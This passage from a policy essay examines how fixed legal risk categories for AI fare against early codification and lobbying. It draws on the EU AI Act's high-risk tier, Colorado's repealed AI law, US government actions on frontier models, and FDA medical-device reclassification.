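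For a small firm, a lot of money depends on the answer. A 2021 study for the Commission, which the institute quotes, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. appliedAI argued in 2023 that unclear categories were therefore slowing investment. The evidence for that is weak so far. In the later study, high-risk start-ups had raised €7.16 million on average and low-risk ones €5.66 million. But those figures date from July 2024, before the Act was in force, when investors had little reason to distinguish between the two groups.

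### The Commission's guidelines

appliedAI asked for official guidance with worked examples in March 2023. The Act later set a deadline of 2 February 2026, and a Commission official signalled a delay one week before it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission published its draft on 19 May. On the Act's original timetable the high-risk duties would have begun 75 days later. Only their postponement to December 2027 spared companies from having to comply on the strength of a draft.

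The draft settles some questions that the list alone left open, including where the boundary lies for CV databases and credit scores. Makers of hiring software already had the clearest answers, though. The Digital Omnibus clarified the definition of "safety component" in the law itself, which resolved part of the problem with that term.

The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the Commission expects national authorities to follow them. That is probably enough certainty for most companies, since they will deal with a national authority long before they reach the EU's Court of Justice. The wording could still change. German chambers of commerce were sending in comments on 20 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft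 high-risk guidelines* (2026).

The draft also covers only classification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidance on the duties themselves is due to follow. A company can use the draft to find out that its product is high-risk and still not know what will satisfy an inspector.

### Colorado's vanishing category

Colorado wrote a "high-risk" category into law in May 2024 and abolished it before it had applied to anyone. The law covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. The category was roughly a rule, but the central duty was a standard, which required companies to use "reasonable care" to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies also had more definite duties, such as impact assessments and notices to consumers. A company could therefore know that the law covered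 it without knowing how much care was enough.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) recounts. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit against the law, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape*. On 14 May 2026, 47 days before the law was due to start, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it.

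Colorado's new law has no "high-risk" category. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Legislators dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though when it was signed, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still have delayed it.

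Colorado's old law would have covered CV-ranking software sold in the state, and the new one probably does too, but the duties changed a great deal and the start date moved twice. A company that began its impact assessments in 2025 paid to prepare for a duty that never came into force, while a competitor that ignored the law saved its money. If legislators do this a few times, sensible companies will wait until the last moment to prepare for new laws, and much of the predictability expected from early codification will be lost.

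The legislators also couldn't learn from how the category worked in practice, because it never went into operation. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the new law responds to complaints about broad scope, potential burdens on business and uncertainty about compliance. Those complaints were mostly predictions. They may have been good ones, but Colorado both fixed and revised its category early, with about the same amount of evidence each time.

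### Two models and no published category

The US government had no published category when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers of the most capable models to let the government review those models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It applied to "covered frontier models", which officials would identify by benchmarks that did not yet exist. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that these benchmarks might never become public because they would be classified.

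Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department eased the controls in stages, and both models were available again on 1 July.

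Anthropic could not have looked up in advance whether its models were at risk of this. The letter named the two models directly, and the government did not publish it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Commerce could in principle have classified them under the published list of controlled items that exporters normally consult. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

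On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who follows technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order says. Conner opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports his argument. By October, officials had still not published their framework. Conner's article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to see it.

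Kaplow's analysis would have favored a standard over a detailed rule here, because only a few companies build such models, each model differs from the last, and Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities only in April. But under a standard, people know in advance what test a judge or official will apply, so they can make an informed prediction. The Commerce Department kept the discretion that a standard allows but did not publish a test.

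Officials have a reason to keep some benchmarks secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. But the government could have published who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions. The executive order's 30-day limit gave developers some certainty about timing, though they had none about coverage.

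### Dates, duties and technical standards

A fixed category makes companies most certain about whether the law covers them, provided that legislators name the use in plain terms. The European Commission's first proposal in 2021 covered CV-ranking tools, and neither three years of negotiation nor the Digital Omnibus changed that. The start date did change, so over those five years the tools' makers could be much less certain about when they would have to comply.

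A company that knows its system is high-risk still knows little about what it must achieve. The Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense. For software that ranks applicants, it is unclear what accuracy means. Detailed technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and authorities must presume that a company that follows them meets the corresponding duties. Thousands of companies need the same answer, so on Kaplow's reasoning it makes sense for experts to work it out once, in advance.

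The technical standards were not ready in time for August 2026, so companies could not be certain of both the deadline and what the duties required. The appliedAI Institute for Europe urged the EU to postpone the high-risk duties to give companies time to put the standards into practice. Keeping the date would have forced companies to meet duties that nobody had yet specified, while moving it penalised those that had prepared on time. Legislators can avoid this choice by setting the deadline a fixed period after the standards are published. Companies would then not know the date in advance, but they would know how long they had and what to prepare for.

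## Whether fixed categories resist lobbying

Supporters of early codification also expect written categories to resist lobbying. Legislators can write them before the affected industry is rich and organised, and a company that later wants a change has to get it through a slow procedure that journalists and opponents can watch.

The AI Act fits the first half of this argument only loosely. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before OpenAI had a presence in Brussels but after its largest investor, Microsoft, had one. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), dates OpenAI's first meeting with Commission officials in Brussels to June 2022. Microsoft and Google also lobbied over the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, the digital industry spent €97 million on EU lobbying in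 2021. It spent €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Those sums cover all EU digital laws, not only the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that the ten biggest technology companies outspend the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and car-making.

### Laws as durable bargains

An established theory supports the second half of the argument, about slow procedures. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, treated a law as a bargain in which an organised group offers legislators votes, campaign contributions and promises of future favours in return for a law that benefits it. The group cannot sue if a later legislature breaks the bargain, so how much it offers depends on how long it expects the law to last.

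Laws last because repeal is slow and because independent judges enforce a law as the legislature that passed it meant it. Repeal needs a majority, time in committee and often the consent of a second chamber. Landes and Posner imagine a dairy industry that persuades Congress to tax margarine heavily. A year later the margarine makers offer Congress a better deal. Congress is too busy to repeal the tax, and independent judges would go on enforcing it, though judges who took orders from the current Congress could stop.

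Suppose the tax is worth 100 a year to the dairies. If it lasts one year, they will pay up to 100 for it. If it can continue, with interest at 10% and a 20% chance each year that the courts strike it down, the first year is worth 80, the second about 58 and the third about 42. The total over ten years is about 281, so the dairies will pay up to 2.8 times as much as they would for a tax that lasts only one year.

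Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that the theory overlooks collective-action problems among legislators and judges, who may have little individual reason to keep the courts independent. This objection challenges the theory's account of how independent courts arise, but it doesn't affect the reasoning that a law is worth more to an interest group if it lasts longer.

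Agencies matter as well as courts, because they apply most regulation from day to day. In 1987 the political scientists McCubbins and Weingast and the economist Noll argued that legislators use procedures to control agencies. According to Shapiro's summary in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, the procedures Congress imposes make an agency more likely to decide as the coalition behind the law would have wished.

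McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's follow-up, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explains why the coalition cannot wait and correct the agency afterwards. In its example, three legislators disagree about how strictly to limit pollution. The first and third pass a compromise, but the agency does something else. The third legislator, who controls what comes to a vote, can now do best by passing a different proposal with the second legislator's support, which leaves both the first and third worse off than their compromise did. The agency's action has changed what can win a majority, even though nobody has changed their mind about pollution. Where several bodies each hold a veto, any one of them can stop the others from correcting a departure that suits it.

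Something similar could happen in the EU, where normally only the Commission can propose a law, and Parliament and the Council of member states must both agree to it. If the Commission's guidelines on the high-risk tier shifted in a way that any one of the three liked, the other two could not pass a law to reverse the shift, although a court might reverse it. The coalition behind the Act therefore had good reason to bind the Commission in advance, and it did so by requiring evidence before the Commission widens the high-risk exemption.

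### A bigger prize

Landes and Posner were writing about laws that favour organised groups, but their arithmetic also applies to laws that protect the public from those groups. If a durable law is worth 2.8 times as much to dairies as a less durable one, a durable exemption is worth 2.8 times as much to a software company, which will lobby harder while legislators are drafting. Afterwards, the slow procedure for changing the law makes any concessions as hard to remove as the rest of it.

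Legislators may also be easiest to persuade when they draft rules early. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, and that in AI the experts are mostly the dominant companies. A legislature that codifies early has fewer independent experts to ask.

A category can also protect large companies from small ones. Landes and Posner cite the American airline law of 1938, which they say Congress designed to foster monopoly prices and keep out new competitors. Critics of AI regulation fear the same result. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, a requirement that OpenAI could afford to meet but many rivals could not.

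Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked people who work on AI policy about this. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, universities and think tanks, and did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They defined regulatory capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so neither heavy lobbying nor a bad law counts as capture by itself.

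Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had no market position to defend, a reason that would not hold for long. An economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument is convincing for the largest models but not for CV-ranking software. A small firm can build such software, and compliance may cost it more than €200,000 in the first year. A former congressional staffer suggested a cheaper strategy, in which a large company gets the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

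Most of the interviewees worried about having rules that were too weak or no rules at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers. The main lobbying campaign over general-purpose systems in the AI Act also aimed to keep them out of a strict category.

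### Drafting: what OpenAI asked for

In 2022 EU legislators were considering whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, should count as high-risk. A Commission record of a June meeting notes that OpenAI's staff "were concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". According to an unnamed Commission source, the staff did not say what kind of regulation they wanted instead. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper explaining what it wanted. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while accepting that people could put it to high-risk uses.

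Perrigo obtained the paper and compared it with the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What Parliament approved in June 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | No such wording; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its output could pass for a person's | The amendment is absent |
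| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | An exemption for systems without a material effect on decisions |
| Let developers update systems for safety without a long reassessment | Perrigo reports no result |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the law had since "evolved substantially".

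Parliament's text was only a position for negotiations with the member states. The resulting Act keeps general-purpose models out of the high-risk tier but puts the largest in the systemic-risk category. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported a separate category for such models. So the company avoided the high-risk tier, which it had argued against, and accepted a category with fewer duties.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's paper caused any of these changes. The requests came before the changes, and some were specific, which is consistent with influence. But Microsoft and Google had made the same main argument, so OpenAI's paper may have added little. Legislators would also have had to address general-purpose models without any lobbying, because the original proposal had no place for them. The removal of the amendment on output that could pass for a person's is better evidence of influence,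 since the law's structure didn't require it, but someone would still have to find out who removed the amendment and why.

The exemption for minor uses did not help everyone who might have wanted it. Under the adopted Act, OpenAI's example of software that drafts job descriptions probably falls outside the high-risk tier, but software that ranks applicants is still high-risk because of the rule on profiling.

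Start-ups lobbied as well. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Interviewees also described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. New entrants have as much reason as incumbents to try to change a category's boundaries while they are still easy to change.

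Companies had more access than their critics. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the Commission held in 2023 were with industry. This figure doesn't show that companies influenced the rules, since officials drafting rules for a technology would meet the people who build it even if they meant to ignore their policy advice.

### Interpretation: standards and comments

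Once a category is law, companies can still lobby over what its words require. For the AI Act, much of this happens in the bodies that write technical standards. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who works at an EU think tank, raised the possibility that companies were deliberately delaying those bodies. The tactic would have worked, because the missing standards became a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. But standards bodies can also fall behind without companies delaying them.

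Researchers know more about interpretation in the United States, where agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider written comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one way companies might use this procedure, "information capture", which means gaining control of a decision by submitting more technical material than regulators or opponents can handle. They gathered comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They then removed mass mailings and short submissions, most of which came from individuals, and extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

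For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture the information regulators use. However, the study counts what commenters supplied and does not test whether agencies acted on it. A company that can speak to officials privately also has less need to cite evidence in its comments.

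Studies disagree about how much comments influence agencies' rules. Tran and colleagues review some early studies that found little sign of business influence, and later ones that found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. An analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite well-resourced groups and then reject their advice, perhaps to prepare for lawsuits.

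*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* directly tested McCubbins and colleagues' theory on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The theory holds that procedures protect the coalition behind a law, so the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors whom Congress meant to benefit. Instead, it was more responsive to the doctors who expected to lose money. Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the comment procedure did not protect the intended beneficiaries as the theory predicts.

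McCubbins and colleagues describe procedures as "fire alarms", which let the people a law protects report an agency that is failing them, so that legislators need not watch it themselves. With hiring software, rejected applicants can only raise the alarm if they know that software ranked them. The Act's duty to notify them would make this possible, but it does not apply until December 2027. The Commission is settling the guidelines on what counts as high-risk before then, and software companies already know that those guidelines affect them.

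### Revision: the Digital Omnibus

The case for durable categories also assumes that revising a statute is hard. EU legislators took more than three years to pass the AI Act. In November 2025, 15 months after it entered into force, the Commission proposed to amend it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, about seven months after the proposal. That is slow compared with a company rewriting its own safety policy but fast for a legislature, and the high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone. Landes and Posner expected old laws to survive because legislators are busy with other things, but this protection disappears when legislators make amending those laws a priority.

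Campaign groups have examined the lobbying most closely. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's November 2025 proposals, which covered data protection as well as AI, with the lobbying papers of companies and trade associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) finds that seven of eight major changes closely match industry lobbying.

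Some matches are very close. The trade association DigitalEurope asked the EU to clarify that data under a code name is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the person, and the Commission proposed nearly that. Others are looser. Google asked for companies to be allowed to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for other purposes. Both would restrict access, but only Google's version would let a company refuse an honest request because it took too much work to answer.

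A count of matches is also a poor measure of influence because the campaigners began with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them. A fairer test would begin with everything that companies, governments and civil society requested and count how many requests each group won. If trade associations made 80 requests (an invented figure) and won seven, their success rate would be low. The campaigners are careful in places, such as when they credit insurers, rather than technology companies, with the proposal to loosen the data protection rule on fully automated decisions.

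That proposal matters to job applicants because data protection law is one of the few protections they have while the AI Act's duties are on hold. A company that cannot get its product out of a fixed category may find it easier to lobby to weaken a related law.

Governments lobbied too. In a position paper, Germany asked for limits on people's access to their data, and Google had sent the German government its own paper on the subject in August 2025. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) follows the separate data protection proposal after it left the Commission. Early in 2026, a group of member states led by Cyprus tried to remove the proposal's most contested parts, and in March a Meta lobbyist emailed a Danish official to ask for a conversation about it. By late October, with Ireland chairing the Council and Germany in support, the member states had restored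 many of those parts despite an open letter from 127 organisations. The email shows that Meta was paying attention, but not that the conversation changed anyone's position, and Ireland and Germany may have had their own reasons.

On AI, companies mainly gained time. The amending law delayed the duties for recruitment tools by 16 months but left the category unchanged. Eva Simon, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, had said that the proposal would delay essential safeguards and give large technology companies what they had lobbied for. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Campaigners for tighter rules also gained something, since the same law restricts AI-generated child abuse material and intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* points out. Stan (2026),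 in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow and digital rights groups think it goes too far, though both would probably say so whatever the law contained.

The postponement is weak evidence of influence, because the technical standards were late and legislators would have had to respond to that even without lobbying. But it suits companies. In Landes and Posner's terms, it is a one-period bargain. It is easier to win than a change of category, because legislators don't have to say that recruitment software is safe. Companies can also ask for another postponement in 2027.

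The coalition for a revision can also differ from the one that passed the law. In the run-up to the Commission's proposal, far-right members of the European Parliament met more often with lobbyists from Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to the campaigners' analysis in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. Bram Vranken, one of the campaigners, attributes this largely to the far right's existing support for deregulation. If he is right, the companies were organising members who already agreed with them rather than persuading others.

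Revisions are not always made in public. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, describe how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties, through limited closed-door consultations that over-represented large companies and those with American links. The European Ombudsman found maladministration. The Commission is now revising its rules on consultation, and Kergueno and colleagues say the revised rules would let a single commissioner decide when to skip it. Under those rules, a later change to the AI Act's categories could face less scrutiny than the original drafting did.

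### Lobbying when nothing is fixed

When a government learns first, companies can gain less from each round of lobbying but have more chances to lobby. Landes and Posner described the same pattern in laws that depend on yearly funding, whose supporters may have to "buy" them again each year. Their example is Prohibition. Opponents of alcohol won a constitutional amendment, about the most durable law available, but enforcing it took large numbers of police, prosecutors and judges, and later Congresses would not pay for them. The amendment lasted 13 years. Testing institutes and incident databases also need annual budgets, as do the inspectors who enforce a fixed category.

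The best-documented example of lobbying before categories are fixed is the United States in early 2024, which had no binding rules specific to general-purpose AI when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. The number of lobbyists working on AI issues had risen by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel of influence. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and the management of information in 9. The interviewers had shown them a list of such channels, so the counts reflect which channels experts found plausible, not how often companies use them.

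Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, but capture is hard to recognise where no rule exists. If companies persuade a legislature to weaken a category, opponents can compare the old text with the new one. They have no such comparison if companies persuade it to commission another study, which may have been a good idea.

Whether frequent reviews favour companies depends on how long each result lasts. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of winning a lighter category at each review. If each review starts afresh, the company holds the lighter category 20% of the time on average, the same as it would from a single decision, even though its chance of winning at least once in five reviews is 67%. Frequent reviews favour companies when a loosened rule is harder to tighten than a strict one is to loosen. That is likely where companies build products around the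 looser rule and would lose out if it were tightened.

Repeated reviews also favour whoever can attend all of them. A trade association has permanent staff in Brussels or Washington, while a group that speaks for job applicants may be able to afford only one serious campaign in ten years, and would do better to use it to seek a durable statute. The earlier two-period model left out the lobbying that follows a wait, so it somewhat understated the disadvantages of waiting.

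The companies also hold most of the evidence that a review would consider. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that developers withheld information about their systems and training data and promoted selected examples of responsible use. One pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Reporting duties would reduce this advantage, but companies have nearly as much reason to lobby against those duties as against the categories that might follow.

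## How regulators revise medical device classes

Regulators have sorted medical devices into risk categories, and corrected their mistakes, for about fifty years. The American system dates from May 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, injured thousands of women. The law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to place every type of device in one of three classes.

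### Three classes and a strict default

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives examples of each class in *Medical Devices* (2009). Class I includes tongue depressors and reading glasses, whose makers need only follow general rules such as good manufacturing practice. Class II includes electrocardiographs and powered bone drills. The FDA can add "special controls" for these devices, such as patient registries or specific guidelines. Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. Their makers must generally obtain premarket approval, which requires evidence, typically from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

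Panels of outside experts recommended a class for each type of device, and the FDA made the final decision by regulation. This took more than a decade and covered about 1,700 types.

To meet the legal definition of class III, a device must be important to health or potentially dangerous, and there must be too little information to tell whether lighter controls would be enough. Any type of device that came onto the market after May 1976 went into class III automatically, unless the FDA found it equivalent to an older device or moved it to a lower class.

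American device law requires a company with a harmless new product to produce evidence if it wants lighter treatment, whereas the AI Act by default leaves officials to find evidence that an unlisted use belongs in Annex III. The American approach puts the work on the party that knows most about the product, but it would keep many harmless products off the market if there were no easier way to enter it.

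### Clearance by resemblance

The easier way to bring a device to market is the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law. A manufacturer notifies the FDA 90 days before it plans to sell a device and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

The FDA's reviewer first checks whether the new device has the same intended use as the existing device it is compared with. If it doesn't, the FDA will not find the two equivalent. Otherwise, the reviewer compares their technology. Differences are acceptable as long as they raise no new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. The reviewer then checks whether the company's descriptions and test data demonstrate equivalence. Most applications need no clinical data, and the FDA does not generally inspect the factory before deciding.

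The 510(k) process costs the FDA much less than premarket approval. In 2005 the agency spent an average of about $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) application and about $870,000, or 48 times as much, reviewing an application for premarket approval. Manufacturers' associations told GAO that the 510(k) process is rigorous and lets the FDA ask for whatever information it needs. GAO also estimated that 86% of the devices cleared from 2005 to 2007 had the same technological characteristics as a device already on the market.

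But a predicate can itself have entered the market through a 510(k) clearance, so small differences can accumulate. GAO noted that a device submitted in 2008 could be compared with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. Suppose, using invented figures, that each version fails 5% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. After 20 such steps, the failure rate is 2.65 times the original, although every comparison looked acceptable. The original may not have been safe either, since nobody had to prove that devices sold before 1976 were safe.

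A predicate can also fail after other companies have relied on it. The FDA cleared the ProteGen sling, a strip of woven material for treating urinary incontinence, in 1996. Its maker withdrew it in 1999 because it was eroding patients' tissue. By then Johnson & Johnson had won clearance for a different sling by comparing it with ProteGen, and other companies later compared their slings with Johnson & Johnson's. ProteGen's withdrawal did not affect any of those clearances. Johnson & Johnson's sling differed in material and design and did much better in later trials, but the clearance process was not designed to find out which later slings shared ProteGen's defect. In a review of ten years of recalls, the FDA (2014) describes newer procedures meant to stop the problems of recalled predicates from carrying over to later devices.

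The same thing could happen with AI products. If a government let companies sell CV-ranking software because it ranked applicants much as the market leader's did, any bias in the leader's rankings would become the accepted standard.

### Class III devices on the lighter route

Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval, but it made an exception, with no end date, for types already on sale in May 1976. Devices of those types, and later devices equivalent to them, could use the 510(k) process until the FDA issued a regulation requiring approval for their type.

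By the late 1980s the FDA had still not acted on many of these device types. In 1990 Congress ordered it to collect safety data from the manufacturers and decide by 1 December 1995 which types to move to a lower class and which to keep in class III. For those it kept, the FDA then had a year to set a schedule for requiring approval. In 1994 the FDA published a strategy covering 117 types, but it included no completion dates.

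GAO found that from 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 class III devices of 24 types through the lighter process. These devices were more likely than class I and II devices to be implantable or life-sustaining, or to pose a significant risk to patients. As of October 2008, 32 years after the original law, 20 of the 24 types could still go through the lighter process. FDA officials told GAO that they were committed to settling the status of the remaining types but gave no date.

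The FDA delayed partly because of the cost. Each device type it moved to premarket approval would have brought in applications that cost far more to review, and a House committee had told it in 1990 to take its limited resources into account. Manufacturers had little reason to complain, because they could keep using the lighter process until the FDA acted.

The category was often right, in that experts had examined these devices and judged them high-risk, but the duty that was supposed to come with it was missing. Counting devices by class would have made the system look strict, even though some of the riskiest products were going through the same review as bone drills.

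### Two upward corrections

Metal-on-metal hips, artificial joints in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, were one of the types left on the lighter route. Surgeons hoped they would last longer than joints with a plastic lining, which matters for younger patients, but the metal surfaces can shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damage the surrounding tissue. The FDA had put the type in class III in 1987, but in 2005 it cleared the ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, through the 510(k) process without a clinical trial.

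The first clear warnings came from abroad. Australia's national joint replacement registry reported in 2007 that patients with ASR hips were having more repeat operations than expected. DePuy recalled the hips worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. British registry data suggested that roughly one patient in eight had needed the implant replaced within five years.

Surgeons insert transvaginal mesh through the vagina to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place, a condition called prolapse. The mesh was adapted from hernia mesh, a class II device, and the FDA cleared the first version for prolapse in 2002. In October 2008 the agency warned doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports in three years of complications from mesh used for prolapse and incontinence. In July 2011 it counted another 2,874 reports and said that serious complications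 of prolapse repair with mesh were not rare.

| Step | Metal-on-metal hips | Transvaginal mesh for prolapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First public warning | 2007 (Australian registry) | October 2008 (FDA notice) |
| Expert panel meets | June 2012 | September 2011 |
| FDA orders makers to study patients | May 2011 | January 2012 |
| FDA proposes stricter approval | January 2013 | May 2014 |
| FDA makes it final | February 2016 | January 2016 |
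| Makers must apply or stop selling | May 2016 | July 2018 |

The final decision came about eight years after the first warning for hip implants, and a little over seven years after it for mesh. Mesh makers then had 30 months to apply for approval. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the last two companies selling mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair to stop, because they had not shown that its benefits outweighed its risks compared with surgery without mesh.

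The two cases followed similar timetables but involved different mistakes. Hip implants were already in the right class but were exempt from a requirement that should have applied to them, so the FDA only had to close the exception. Mesh was in the wrong class because officials had defined the category by material, although the danger depended on where the surgeon placed it. The FDA split the category, moving mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair into class III and leaving hernia mesh in class II.

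Most surgeons had given up metal-on-metal hips well before the agency acted in 2016, and DePuy announced in 2013 that it would stop selling the last of them. The formal correction therefore prevented fewer injuries than its legal importance suggests, though it does stop companies from bringing the design back without a trial. Informal correction, like the surgeons' move away from these hips, depends on buyers who can see the harm. Surgeons see the patients whose hips fail, but employers that use ranking software rarely learn what became of the people they turned down.

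Neither kind of correction did much to help people who already had the implants. A company can stop selling a hip implant at once, but removing one takes another operation, and surgeons often cannot take out all of a mesh that has grown into the tissue. This matches the case in the two-period model where harm from the first period continues into the second, which makes a late correction much less valuable.

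### Moving devices down

The FDA also moves devices into lower classes when experience suggests it has been too strict. In 1998 it approved the first software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check, and regulated it as a class III device. In June 2018 it proposed moving such software to class II, along with similar programs for finding lung nodules and tooth decay, and it did so in January 2020. Makers of new versions could then use the 510(k) process if they met special controls on how they tested the software and described its performance.

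The correction came more than 21 years after the first approval. Regulators faced less pressure to make it than to reclassify hip implants and mesh, because nobody reports an injury from a product that never reached the market. Companies that have already paid for premarket approval may even prefer a strict class, because their competitors must also pay for approval.

A new device with no predicate is in class III by default, however harmless it is. In 1997 Congress added a quicker route to a lower class, called De Novo. The device's maker can ask the FDA to put it in class I or II by showing that general or special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. At first a company had to apply for 510(k) clearance and be refused before it could ask. Since 2012 it has been able to ask directly.

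In April 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorise IDx-DR, an AI program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients. The FDA put it in class II and wrote special controls for the new device type. In 2020 another company, Eyenuk, received 510(k) clearance for a similar program using IDx-DR as its predicate.

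De Novo combines early codification with learning first. The strict default applies from the start, so a device can't escape review just because lawmakers didn't foresee it. Regulators define a more precise category later, when a company presents an actual product with evidence about it. The weakness is that they then base a whole category on one application. If the special controls for the first device don't cover a danger, later devices based on it will have the same gap, as with any other predicate.

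### Orders instead of rules

Until 2012, the FDA generally had to write a regulation to change the class of an existing device type. That meant publishing a proposed rule, answering comments, analysing the economic effects and often waiting for review by the White House budget office. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, signed that July, replaced this with an administrative order. The FDA must still publish a proposal, consult an expert panel and consider comments, but it no longer has to complete the rest of the rulemaking process.

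The decisions on hips, mesh and mammography software all took this form, as did two other well-known ones.

| Device | Proposed | Final | Months | Result |
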